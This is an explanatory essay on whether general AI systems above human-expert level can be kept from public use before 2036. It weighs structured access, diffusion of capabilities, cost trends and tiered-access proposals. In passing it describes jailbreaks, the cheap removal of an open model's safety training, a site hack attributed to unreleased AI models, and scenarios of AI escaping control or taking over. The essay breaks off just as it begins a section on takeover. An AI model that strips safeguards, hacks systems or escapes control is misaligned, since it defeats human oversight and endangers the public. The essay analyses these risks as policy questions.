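# Can general AI systems above human-expert level be kept from public use within a decade?

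## What it would mean to keep such a system from public use

General AI systems are models that can work on many kinds of intellectual task, such as writing, programming, mathematics and research. Earlier systems typically did one thing, like playing Go or predicting the shape of a protein. The strongest general systems come from a small number of frontier developers, which are companies or public bodies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Most of these developers sell access to anyone who opens an account. As the models approach human-expert level, and in some areas pass it, some people inside and outside the companies argue that developers should stop selling access to the public. Whether public access can be stopped depends on what developers and governments are able to do between now and the end of 2036.

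Public use means use by anyone who signs up for, pays for or downloads the system without individual vetting. It does not include use by organisations that the developer has checked and approved, such as a hospital or a defence ministry.

### Why anyone wants restrictions

One motive for keeping such a system from public use is to prevent misuse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites a recent OpenAI project in which AI found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Each flaw would let a user with limited rights on a machine gain more. An attacker who ran the same search would have a large number of unpatched flaws to exploit. In biology, the fear is that a small group could get from AI the kind of help that would otherwise require specialists it could never recruit. In November 2025, OpenAI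 named AI-enabled bioterrorism as an area where companies and governments need to cooperate, according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025).

The other motive is to prevent loss of control, in which a system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they either cannot detect this or cannot stop it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that he believed no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In November he proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits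 on AI development* (The Straits Times). He did not say where the first limit should be.

The two motives call for different restrictions. Keeping a model from the public directly addresses misuse by strangers, but it does much less about a model escaping its developer's control, because that can happen inside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Someone who mainly fears loss of control may therefore prefer limits on training and see limits on release as second-best.

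### How high the bar is

An above-expert general system is an AI system that outperforms nearly all human experts across most intellectual tasks. This definition treats performance and generality as separate requirements, as Morris and colleagues (2023) did for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Levels of AGI*. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, meets only the performance requirement. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes the Morris scale, which includes the 50th percentile of skilled adults ("Competent"), the 90th ("Expert"), the 99th ("Virtuoso") and, at the top, a level above all humans.

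*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most demanding definition in regular use among forecasters. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, which is sensible because better tools would otherwise keep raising the human standard.

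Looser definitions are common. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This doesn't require a system to outperform humans in every occupation, and the humans may be of average ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for systems with roughly median human ability. They reserve "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and they place expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks somewhere between the two.

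The choice of definition can settle the question before any evidence is considered. Axios reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of the arrival of AGI. If they were right by OpenAI's definition, the public already has the system that would be restricted. If the definition is superintelligence, there may be nothing to restrict before 2036. The question is still open under the expert-level definition.

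The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only "commercially available" systems, so a model that a company keeps to itself would never qualify, however capable it was. A date forecast using that definition therefore depends partly on when companies release their systems, and successful withholding would push it back. To assess whether restriction works, a system has to count as soon as it exists, whether or not anybody can buy it and whatever it costs to run.

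### Where capability stood in late 2026

In mathematics, AI had gone beyond what experts had managed unaided. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

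How much of this was Claude's work is less certain. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also said he had steered the research toward a promising approach. So the result came from a strong mathematician and a model working together. The pace is still striking. In August, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased Claude had raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The company added that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. A proof followed three months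 later, whether or not it used those techniques.

Nobody has shown an AI system that outperforms human experts across the board. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to meet even their median-human threshold for AGI. Mills reports that the internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic had yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Her article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, which calls for some caution, though they have little motive to play the models down.

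The AI products on public sale seem to perform unevenly in use. Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models on his weblog, covered the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and noted that it scored a little below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. He quoted a reviewer who had asked Astra to build a new level for a video game. After two hours, the model stopped to ask the reviewer which of two internally named video files one of its sub-processes should write to, which he had no way of knowing. This is one anecdote, but a professional in the top tenth of the trade would not do this. High test scores are also not enough to show that a system can do a professional's job. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) argued that complex benchmarks are a flawed way to anticipate when AI can do a job, and used as its example OpenAI's GDPval, which hundreds of experts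 helped build from realistic work tasks.

The public products are also a poor guide to how capable existing systems are. According to Mills's sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. The first general system above expert level may well run inside a company for some time before outsiders know about it.

### The range of access

A developer has several options between keeping a system inside its laboratory and offering it as a free download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews earlier work that treats release as a gradient, with developers giving up more control as they move toward openness. Four positions on this gradient matter here.

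| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment only | The developer's own staff and systems | Decide on every use; change, pause or delete the model |
| Gated access | People or organisations that the developer or a government has approved | Verify identity, log use, revoke access, patch or retire the model |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who signs up or pays | Filter requests, monitor and close accounts, update safeguards, shut the service down |
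| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |

Withholding means keeping a trained model from all outside users, temporarily or permanently. Its developer may still use it every day, including to build the next model, so a company can gain a great deal from a system it never sells.

Under gated access, the developer knows who is using the system. Toh and Jain would confine the most capable systems to vetted organisations, with records that trace each use to an accountable party. On a public service, the developer has many of the same technical controls but serves millions of people it doesn't know, and it relies on safeguards: training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring accounts and checking identities. Many of the filters are classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they classify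 as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards were meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works for most blocked requests. A developer that finds a jailbreak can fix the weakness but can't take back the answers people have already received.

A developer that offers a model through a public service can later move to gated access by closing accounts, but it cannot recall weights it has released openly. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model on private hardware, alter it and pass it on. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

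Some of the people Mills spoke to see another arrangement, in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders reach them through products for particular fields, such as science or enterprise work. If such a product gives access to only a narrow part of a model's abilities, its customers are not using an above-expert general system, even though one produces their answers.

### Three claims that people run together

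"The public can be kept from dangerous AI" may mean any of three things.

Exclusion means that no member of the public can use a general AI system above human-expert level, from any source, before the end of 2036. Blocking means that the public can use such a system, but safeguards shut off its dangerous abilities. Delay means that the public gets the same capability later than the developers do.

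Evidence for blocking or delay does not establish exclusion. If a company shows that its filters stop practically every request for help with a pathogen, that is good evidence for blocking, and it may be all that someone worried about bioterrorism wants. But customers would still have a system better at engineering, law and mathematics than nearly anyone they could hire, so exclusion would have failed as soon as the service opened. A fixed delay keeps the public behind the frontier but does not limit how capable a system the public eventually gets. If a developer kept every new model to itself for a year, the public would still get an above-expert general system a year after the developer did.

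Without a deliberate restriction, high costs will not keep such a system from public use for long either. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. On that trend, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that the trend may not continue and that more advanced systems may need far more computing to begin with. Still, a small firm could afford by the end of the decade a capability that only a giant company can afford early in it.

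### The window and the four conditions

The decade in question runs to the end of 2036, and a general AI system above expert level could exist before then. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years, or by 2033. Forecasters' dates fall on both sides of 2036. If no such system exists by then, the public will have been excluded only because there was nothing to use, so the useful question is what happens once one exists. The task is harder the earlier the system arrives, because one built at the start of 2028 would have to be kept from public use for nine years, and one built at the start of 2035 for only two.

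Keeping such a system from public use requires four conditions to hold at once. First, its developers must hold it back, even when rivals are selling and investors are waiting. Second, safeguards must work on anything they do release. Developers will keep selling something, perhaps a limited version of a strong system, and customers will get the full system as soon as somebody breaks the limits. Third, no equivalent system can become available from elsewhere, whether from a less cautious company, from a foreign laboratory, as open weights, or through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. The main measure of this pressure is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and in a downloadable one. Fourth, governments must support the restriction, or at least not undo it by ordering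 release or protecting those who release the system.

If any one of these four conditions fails, the system may reach the public. As an illustration, all four would hold about 41% of the time if each had an independent 80% chance of holding. But the conditions are not independent. A law that binds every developer in a country makes withholding a system less costly for each of them, because none loses customers to a domestic rival. A strong open-weight model from abroad weakens the incentive to withhold an equivalent, because a company that does so gives up revenue without keeping the capability from anyone.

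## The case that developers can restrict access for years

The idea that developers can control who uses a strong model came out of an argument about publishing. Until about 2019, AI researchers commonly put their trained models online for anyone to download, and those who worried about misuse asked which files to withhold. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this was the wrong question, because a developer can let people use a model without giving them the file, which they could inspect and copy.

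His example of partial publication going wrong is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers thought its replies were too often offensive, so they published the model without the final code needed to produce text. The model was unusable as published, but anyone who found substitute code online could use it fully.

Structured access, the alternative he proposed, needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can train these limits into the model or vet customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop customers from removing the limits or building a copy that lacks them. Both kinds of control are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers, because customers have no file to alter and a cap on queries slows down anyone trying to train an imitation on the answers. The developer can also revise the rules later,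 which matters because the effects of a new technology are hard to forecast. OpenAI's GPT-3 service, which opened in 2020, was an early example. It admitted only approved users, banned some uses, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out an early version of the release gradient, with six levels from fully closed to fully open. One level is staged release, in which a developer opens up a model step by step. Solaiman placed the main language models from 2018 to 2022 on this scale and found that the more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be at the closed end. Restriction was therefore already common before anyone had a model near expert level. She also recorded a case in which restriction failed. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers,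 but the weights leaked 12 days later.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues went further and argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release as open weights, "at least initially". They accepted that these models might become safe to release later, as society's defences improved.

None of these works claims that developers can keep the public from using strong systems. Shevlane wanted tools to spread widely while their designs stayed private, and Seger and colleagues counted GPT-4, which anyone could pay to use, as a restricted model. People who want to exclude the public are using the same controls for a stricter purpose than their inventors intended.

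### A small number of owners

The first argument for lasting restriction is that few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could do so. They put the computing cost at $10–100 million and cited a projection of $1–10 billion within a few years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total presumably includes serving customers as well as training, but a newcomer would struggle to match even a fraction of it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which is critical of restriction, also reports that the computing needed for advanced training keeps becoming more concentrated, and that prices have fallen most steeply for running finished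 models. The cost of training protects only the newest systems, because matching an old frontier model costs far less than building a new one.

If a few companies own the best models and serve them from their own machines, they can vary access by user and purpose. They have tried this hardest in cybersecurity. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which OpenAI checks the identity of people doing high-risk security work, offers companies a separate route, and invites a smaller group to use more permissive models. OpenAI later described expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. A developer can therefore vet thousands of people, but vetting many more would be harder, and Solaiman points out that approved users can share a login or a screen with people who weren't approved.

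Finally, a delay is useful even if it is temporary. Seger and colleagues write that publishing a flaw in ordinary software tends to help defenders, because attackers would probably have found it anyway, and a patch usually fixes it completely and reaches users through automatic updates. They expect flaws in AI models to take longer to fix and the fixes to be less complete. Defenders therefore gain more from getting a strong model first than from getting it when everyone else does.

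Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) makes this case for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The company expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That may be long enough to patch a lot of software, but preparing for engineered diseases would take longer because it involves laboratories, factories and hospitals.

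### If the system is expensive to run

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, gave a reason to think restriction might become easier. Developers can get better answers from a model by using more computing to train it, or by letting it compute for longer on each task. If most of the improvement comes from the second method, the model file alone is worth less, because anyone who obtains it must also pay for the longer computing each time they use it.

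Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in the computing used to run a model helps about as much as a fivefold increase in the computing used to train it. Running a model with 100 times the computing then helps about as much as training it with 25 times the computing, but a given stock of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people who now do the work, and open weights would do less to spread dangerous abilities.

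Later in the year, Ord (2025) stated this more cautiously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, where he expects open weights to matter only "somewhat" less and adds an exception. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need good answers to just a few questions, and can afford to spend heavily on each one. Extra computing also improves weaker models, so more models become good enough for the purpose. High running costs would thus keep most people from using such a system every day but do much less to stop a determined attacker.

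Running costs would keep the public out until 2036 only if above-expert performance needed very heavy computing and kept needing it for years. Neither is safe to assume. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable increases in computing per task. Models use more computing partly because they now do bigger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them.

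Prices may also fall faster than the fourfold a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate for a fixed workload. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance drops roughly five to ten times a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. At those rates, a system that is a thousand times too expensive for ordinary customers becomes affordable in three to a little over four years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* makes the same argument in reply to Ord.

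Extra computing can make restriction harder by letting a small model perform as well as a larger one. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a technique that raised Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting.

People can also rent computing they could never afford to buy. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 2 70B cost $1.7–3.4 million to train but about $4 an hour to run on rented chips. Running a copy nonstop for a year would therefore cost about $35,000, or 1–2% of the cost of training. An above-expert general system would need far more hardware, but a cloud company could download open weights once and sell access by the minute. There may be plenty of capacity for this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model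 agents at once, or billions of agents built on efficient open models. High running costs could keep the public from using such a system for the first few years after it appears, but probably not for most of a decade unless cloud companies also refuse to host it.

### Who would set the tiers

Recent proposals would take the decision about access away from individual developers. Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (2026) sorts systems into three tiers. AI for Learning is open to all and deliberately limited in ability. AI for Exploration serves researchers and businesses, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Full-Scale Frontier AI is for vetted organisations in fields such as defence, aviation and finance, and nobody may publish its weights.

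A system's tier depends on four measures: what it can do, how independently it acts, how much damage it could cause in its field, and what its developer offers it for and has shown about its safety. The highest result on any one measure sets the tier. A tutor for schoolchildren that could also design pathogens would go in the top tier, whatever its developer called it. A general system above human-expert level would also go there, so the proposal would exclude the public from using such systems, with exceptions for approved organisations.

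Toh and Jain consider three candidates for assigning the tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody checks their work. Legislators have authority, but they are slow and their thresholds are crude. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, together with an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical rules of the internet. The IETF comparison makes the proposal look stronger than it is. Companies follow IETF standards because equipment that does not meet them cannot communicate with other companies' equipment, whereas a developer that ignored an access tier would lose nothing technically and might gain customers.

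*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also proposes tiers of openness based on evidence that a model is safe. It found no commonly adopted standard for deciding which models to release as open weights, and noted that Meta had released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Any such scheme gives somebody a great deal of power over everyone else's access. Shevlane argues that releasing a model's files would do little to spread that power, because each person could use the model but would have no say in how others used it. For the public to have a say, he argues, governments or civil society bodies must set the rules that developers apply, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children.

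### Pathogens, uranium and encryption

Supporters of restriction often point to other dangerous things that most people cannot get. Shevlane compares AI developers to laboratories that print DNA to order. These laboratories screen each order, and the customer receives the DNA without owning the machine, much as a user receives answers without owning the model. A laboratory can check orders against the sequences of known pathogens, but a request to an AI for help with code or chemistry often looks the same whether or not the person means harm. DNA printers are also spreading, and Shevlane mentions calls to build locks into them. With AI, researchers have repeatedly shown that people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

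Like AI models, live pathogens can multiply once they escape, and only a few laboratories are allowed to handle the most dangerous ones. However, a thief needs training to keep a stolen sample alive, grow it and avoid infection. Running a copied model takes only suitable hardware, and the model can help the thief learn to use it.

Nuclear material is the comparison most favourable to restriction. Enriching uranium takes large plants and specialised equipment, and inspectors can measure the output. Training a frontier model also takes large facilities and specialised equipment, which governments can monitor. But once a model is trained, copying it costs almost nothing, whereas every additional bomb needs more uranium. Seger and colleagues noted that model weights in 2023 usually took up less than 256 gigabytes, and that people could share them without trace. Meta gave the first LLaMA only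 to selected researchers, but its weights were public a week later.

Encryption is the better comparison for a model that has left its developer's servers. In the 1990s, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software. Programs such as PGP, which encrypts email, spread abroad over the internet anyway, and Washington dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. But this precedent overstates how hard it would be to restrict models that are still on their developers' servers. The developers of the first above-expert general system would, for a time, hold the only working copies. No small group of companies ever had that control over encryption software, because a competent programmer could write it from published research and run it on a home computer.

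### Whether the leaders can hold together

That advantage lasts only as long as every company able to build such a system withholds it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release as open weights. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect their tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

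Supporters of this view reply that only a few companies have to agree, and that they want similar things. Each can keep using its best model internally, and each would suffer if a rival's product caused a disaster, because the public and the government would probably turn against the whole industry. If a company would restrict access but only if it were sure its rivals would too, a common rule would help more than persuasion. Pachocki's call for developers to agree on limits shows that the idea has support inside a leading company, although he was more concerned with development than with public release.

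A rule against public release is also easier to monitor than a rule against training, because a company can hide a training run, at least for a while, but can't secretly sell a product to the public.

But the group of developers keeps growing. The more firmly the leaders hold back, the more customers a newcomer can attract by selling a comparable system or giving one away. If Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months also held for an above-expert general system, an agreement among the first few developers would delay public release by about a year. To keep a system built in 2028 from the public until the end of 2036, they would have to bring each new developer into the agreement before it released its own system, including companies in countries that may see no reason to join.

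## The case that restrictions only delay public access

The group of developers keeps growing because matching an existing AI model gets cheaper every year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) built a simple model of who gets a capability and when. It starts with the money a developer spends on computing. Chip prices determine how many calculations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the resulting AI model performs. In their notation, performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent, f_h converts money into calculations and f_a converts calculations into performance.

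Chips and algorithms both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any fixed budget achieves more. This also helps the biggest spenders, so they stay ahead even as other developers reach their earlier level of performance.

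### Who gets a capability, and when

Pilz and colleagues describe how an imaginary "Capability X" would reach three kinds of developer. A large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier gets it first and may have a monopoly for a while. A company with a moderate budget, which isn't trying to lead, gets it next. Eventually an individual or a small research group can afford to train a model with Capability X, but by then the large company has something much better.

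The public could get access before that last step if one company with a moderate budget built an above-expert general system and then sold access or published the weights. Suppose the first such system cost $10 billion to train in 2030, and the cost of matching it fell threefold a year. A developer with $1 billion could match it in about two years and one with $100 million in about four, well before the end of 2036. Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will release the system. If each developer able to build it had an independent 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all of them would withhold it would be 59% with five developers and 21% with fifteen.

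Real developers have neither the constant budgets nor the identical algorithms that the basic model assumes. The leaders' budgets have grown faster than other developers', so the leaders reach each new level earlier than they otherwise would. They have also become secretive. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023, and followers must now rediscover much of what the leaders know. Both trends lengthen the followers' wait. Published or stolen weights shorten it, because whoever gets them doesn't have to pay to train the model.

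Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will fade. In their model, each addition of computing power improves performance less than the one before, so even a company that scales up exponentially faster than others eventually gains little advantage over them. Whether this happens depends partly on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that accuracy on a benchmark has a maximum, so models with small budgets eventually catch up on it, whereas the length of task a model can complete has no maximum in theory. But even if the leaders stayed ahead permanently, restrictions on their systems could still only delay public access, because the public would get an above-expert general system once somebody else reached that level and released it.

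### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She agrees that AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, but objects that the proposal targets a fixed capability. A government can find out who is building the most powerful model by watching the few sites with enough advanced chips, but to stop anyone from getting AI help with smallpox, it must control a capability that requires less hardware every year.

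To show where this leads, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. At first, inspectors could watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner would use the buffer to prepare. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. For cybersecurity, they include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a major attack. Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open-weight releases, and Toner supports limited restrictions for this reason. They can also lengthen it by better forecasting what models will soon be able to do, so that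 preparation starts earlier. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote.

Governments have begun to think about hacking in similar terms. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think they can restrict these abilities to benign users. An analysis in Just Security also concludes that Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model only buys time, and notes that at least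 one group had already gained unauthorised access through an Anthropic vendor.

The buffer may still be too short. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and that infrastructure operators may be very hard to reform. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to tools that help criminals, but they have no experience of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

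### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control. They want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working.

Critics of restriction think it cannot last because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and criminals can ignore licensing rules. A state or a rich company can easily afford even the best models. Restriction also leaves society exposed if it fails. A single leak can defeat it, and when most applications depend on a few models, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

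Resilience puts defences closer to the harm. Email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message even if the model that wrote it could not have detected its purpose, and they work just as well if a person wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which AI could far surpass people. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always gained through tools, so they would compare an AI system with a person who uses AI. They expect few tasks to resemble chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing, and predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

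An above-expert general system only has to outperform experts working without it, so these doubts about superintelligence leave open whether the public will get one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about tools, excluding the public would do more harm, because only approved organisations would have experts working with the system.

The journalist Derek Thompson replied to Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted much of what they said about the economy but thought that AI's risks could justify extraordinary government action, including barring companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that the public is at most a few months behind the frontier. They accepted that a short delay can help defenders, but argued that a lasting restriction would have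 to cover ordinary paid access as well as open weights, and that governments would need ever more power to enforce it.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite software that finds security flaws automatically as a precedent. Such tools have long worked at a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, but defenders became safer by adopting them. The early internet was much rougher, and they concede that fifteen-year-olds could take down leading websites. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient work resilience needs, such as passing laws, funding upgrades and coordinating agencies. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money from those upgrades.

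The case for resilience is weakest where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour, such as open model releases, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take a more moderate position. They expect restrictions to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, but recommend combining them with adaptation. This seems the safer reading of the evidence, because even a restriction that eventually fails can give a vaccine programme another year to work.

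### Whether the leaders' advantage could last

A supporter of restriction can accept that capabilities spread but argue that the leaders will always have better models for defense. The leaders could use their newest model to find and fix the flaws that last year's model would exploit. Even if everyone's models were equally good, the leaders could run many more copies. Toner thinks this approach can work to some extent in some cases.

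But if the defence works and operators patch the flaws, there is little reason to keep the old model from anyone. In some fields, such as biology, defence may never catch up. That would justify blocking help with pathogens indefinitely, but not keeping a system's engineering or legal skills from the public.

A more serious challenge to the delay argument is that an above-expert system could do AI research for its owner. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leaders might deploy automated workers to improve their own chips and algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. At that pace, a rival one year behind would trail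 by more than ten years of progress at the ordinary rate.

It is very uncertain whether AI progress could accelerate by itself, without more chips or more human researchers. It did so in 49% of the simulations in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He found that models are probably gaining the ability to automate research tasks fast enough for this, but that it is unclear whether they are becoming efficient enough at those tasks.

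A huge lead would not necessarily keep others from reaching expert level. Even if the leader's abilities were growing ten times as fast as before, a follower would only have to match the leader's old system, and any efficiency gains that leaked out would make this cheaper. The leader would also have less reason to withhold the old system once it had a much better one, and might well sell it.

Automated research could make the wait longer if its discoveries stayed inside the company, because competitors could no longer learn from published papers or from staff who changed jobs. Making the exclusion last would probably take far more power than declining to sell a product, because the leading company or its government would have to stop others from building such systems, for instance by controlling the supply of chips or sabotaging rival projects.

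So the reply mostly supports a longer delay, which could still keep a system from the public until the end of 2036 if the system arrived late enough. If automated research stretched a two-year wait to four, a system built in 2028 would reach the public in 2032, and one built in 2034 would reach it in 2038. The extra time might also be less useful than it seems, because in a period of very fast progress new threats would arrive sooner, while hospitals and vaccine factories would take nearly as long to prepare as they do now.

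### How to tell which position is right

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access through one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The two positions imply different answers, which can be checked against later evidence.

| What to look at | If restrictions only delay access | If restrictions can last |
|---|---|---|
| A capability that its first developer withholds | Another source offers it to the public within a few years | It stays out of public use while the first few developers withhold it |
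| The open-weight lag | It stays steady or shrinks, even as frontier spending grows | It lengthens as training gets more expensive and methods stay secret |
| Developers able to reach a given level | Their number keeps rising | Their number stays small |
| Gated models whose developer has built a better one | They, or equally capable models, go on public sale | They stay gated, and so do their equivalents |

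Both positions are consistent with the leading developers staying ahead and with a restriction holding for six months or a year. The strongest evidence against the delay position would be a general capability that stayed out of public use for four or five years even though many customers wanted it and other developers were trying to match it. A narrow capability that nobody tried to copy would not count as evidence against it.

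## The case against withholding finished systems

Critics of withholding finished systems think the danger begins when a company puts a finished model to work on its own research. Supporters of lasting restriction and people who expect only a delay both think it begins later, at public release. The critics therefore see little safety in keeping a model from the public while its developer uses it every day. Some of them want companies to release finished systems sooner, so that outsiders know what exists and can use it. Others want limits on training, so that nobody builds the most dangerous systems before people can control them.

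### The risk from internal use

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 note from the AI Futures Project, argues for earlier release. The project is a forecasting group that also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might escape human control. The note is mainly about takeover, in which an AI seizes control of the world for its own ends or on behalf of a small group of people.

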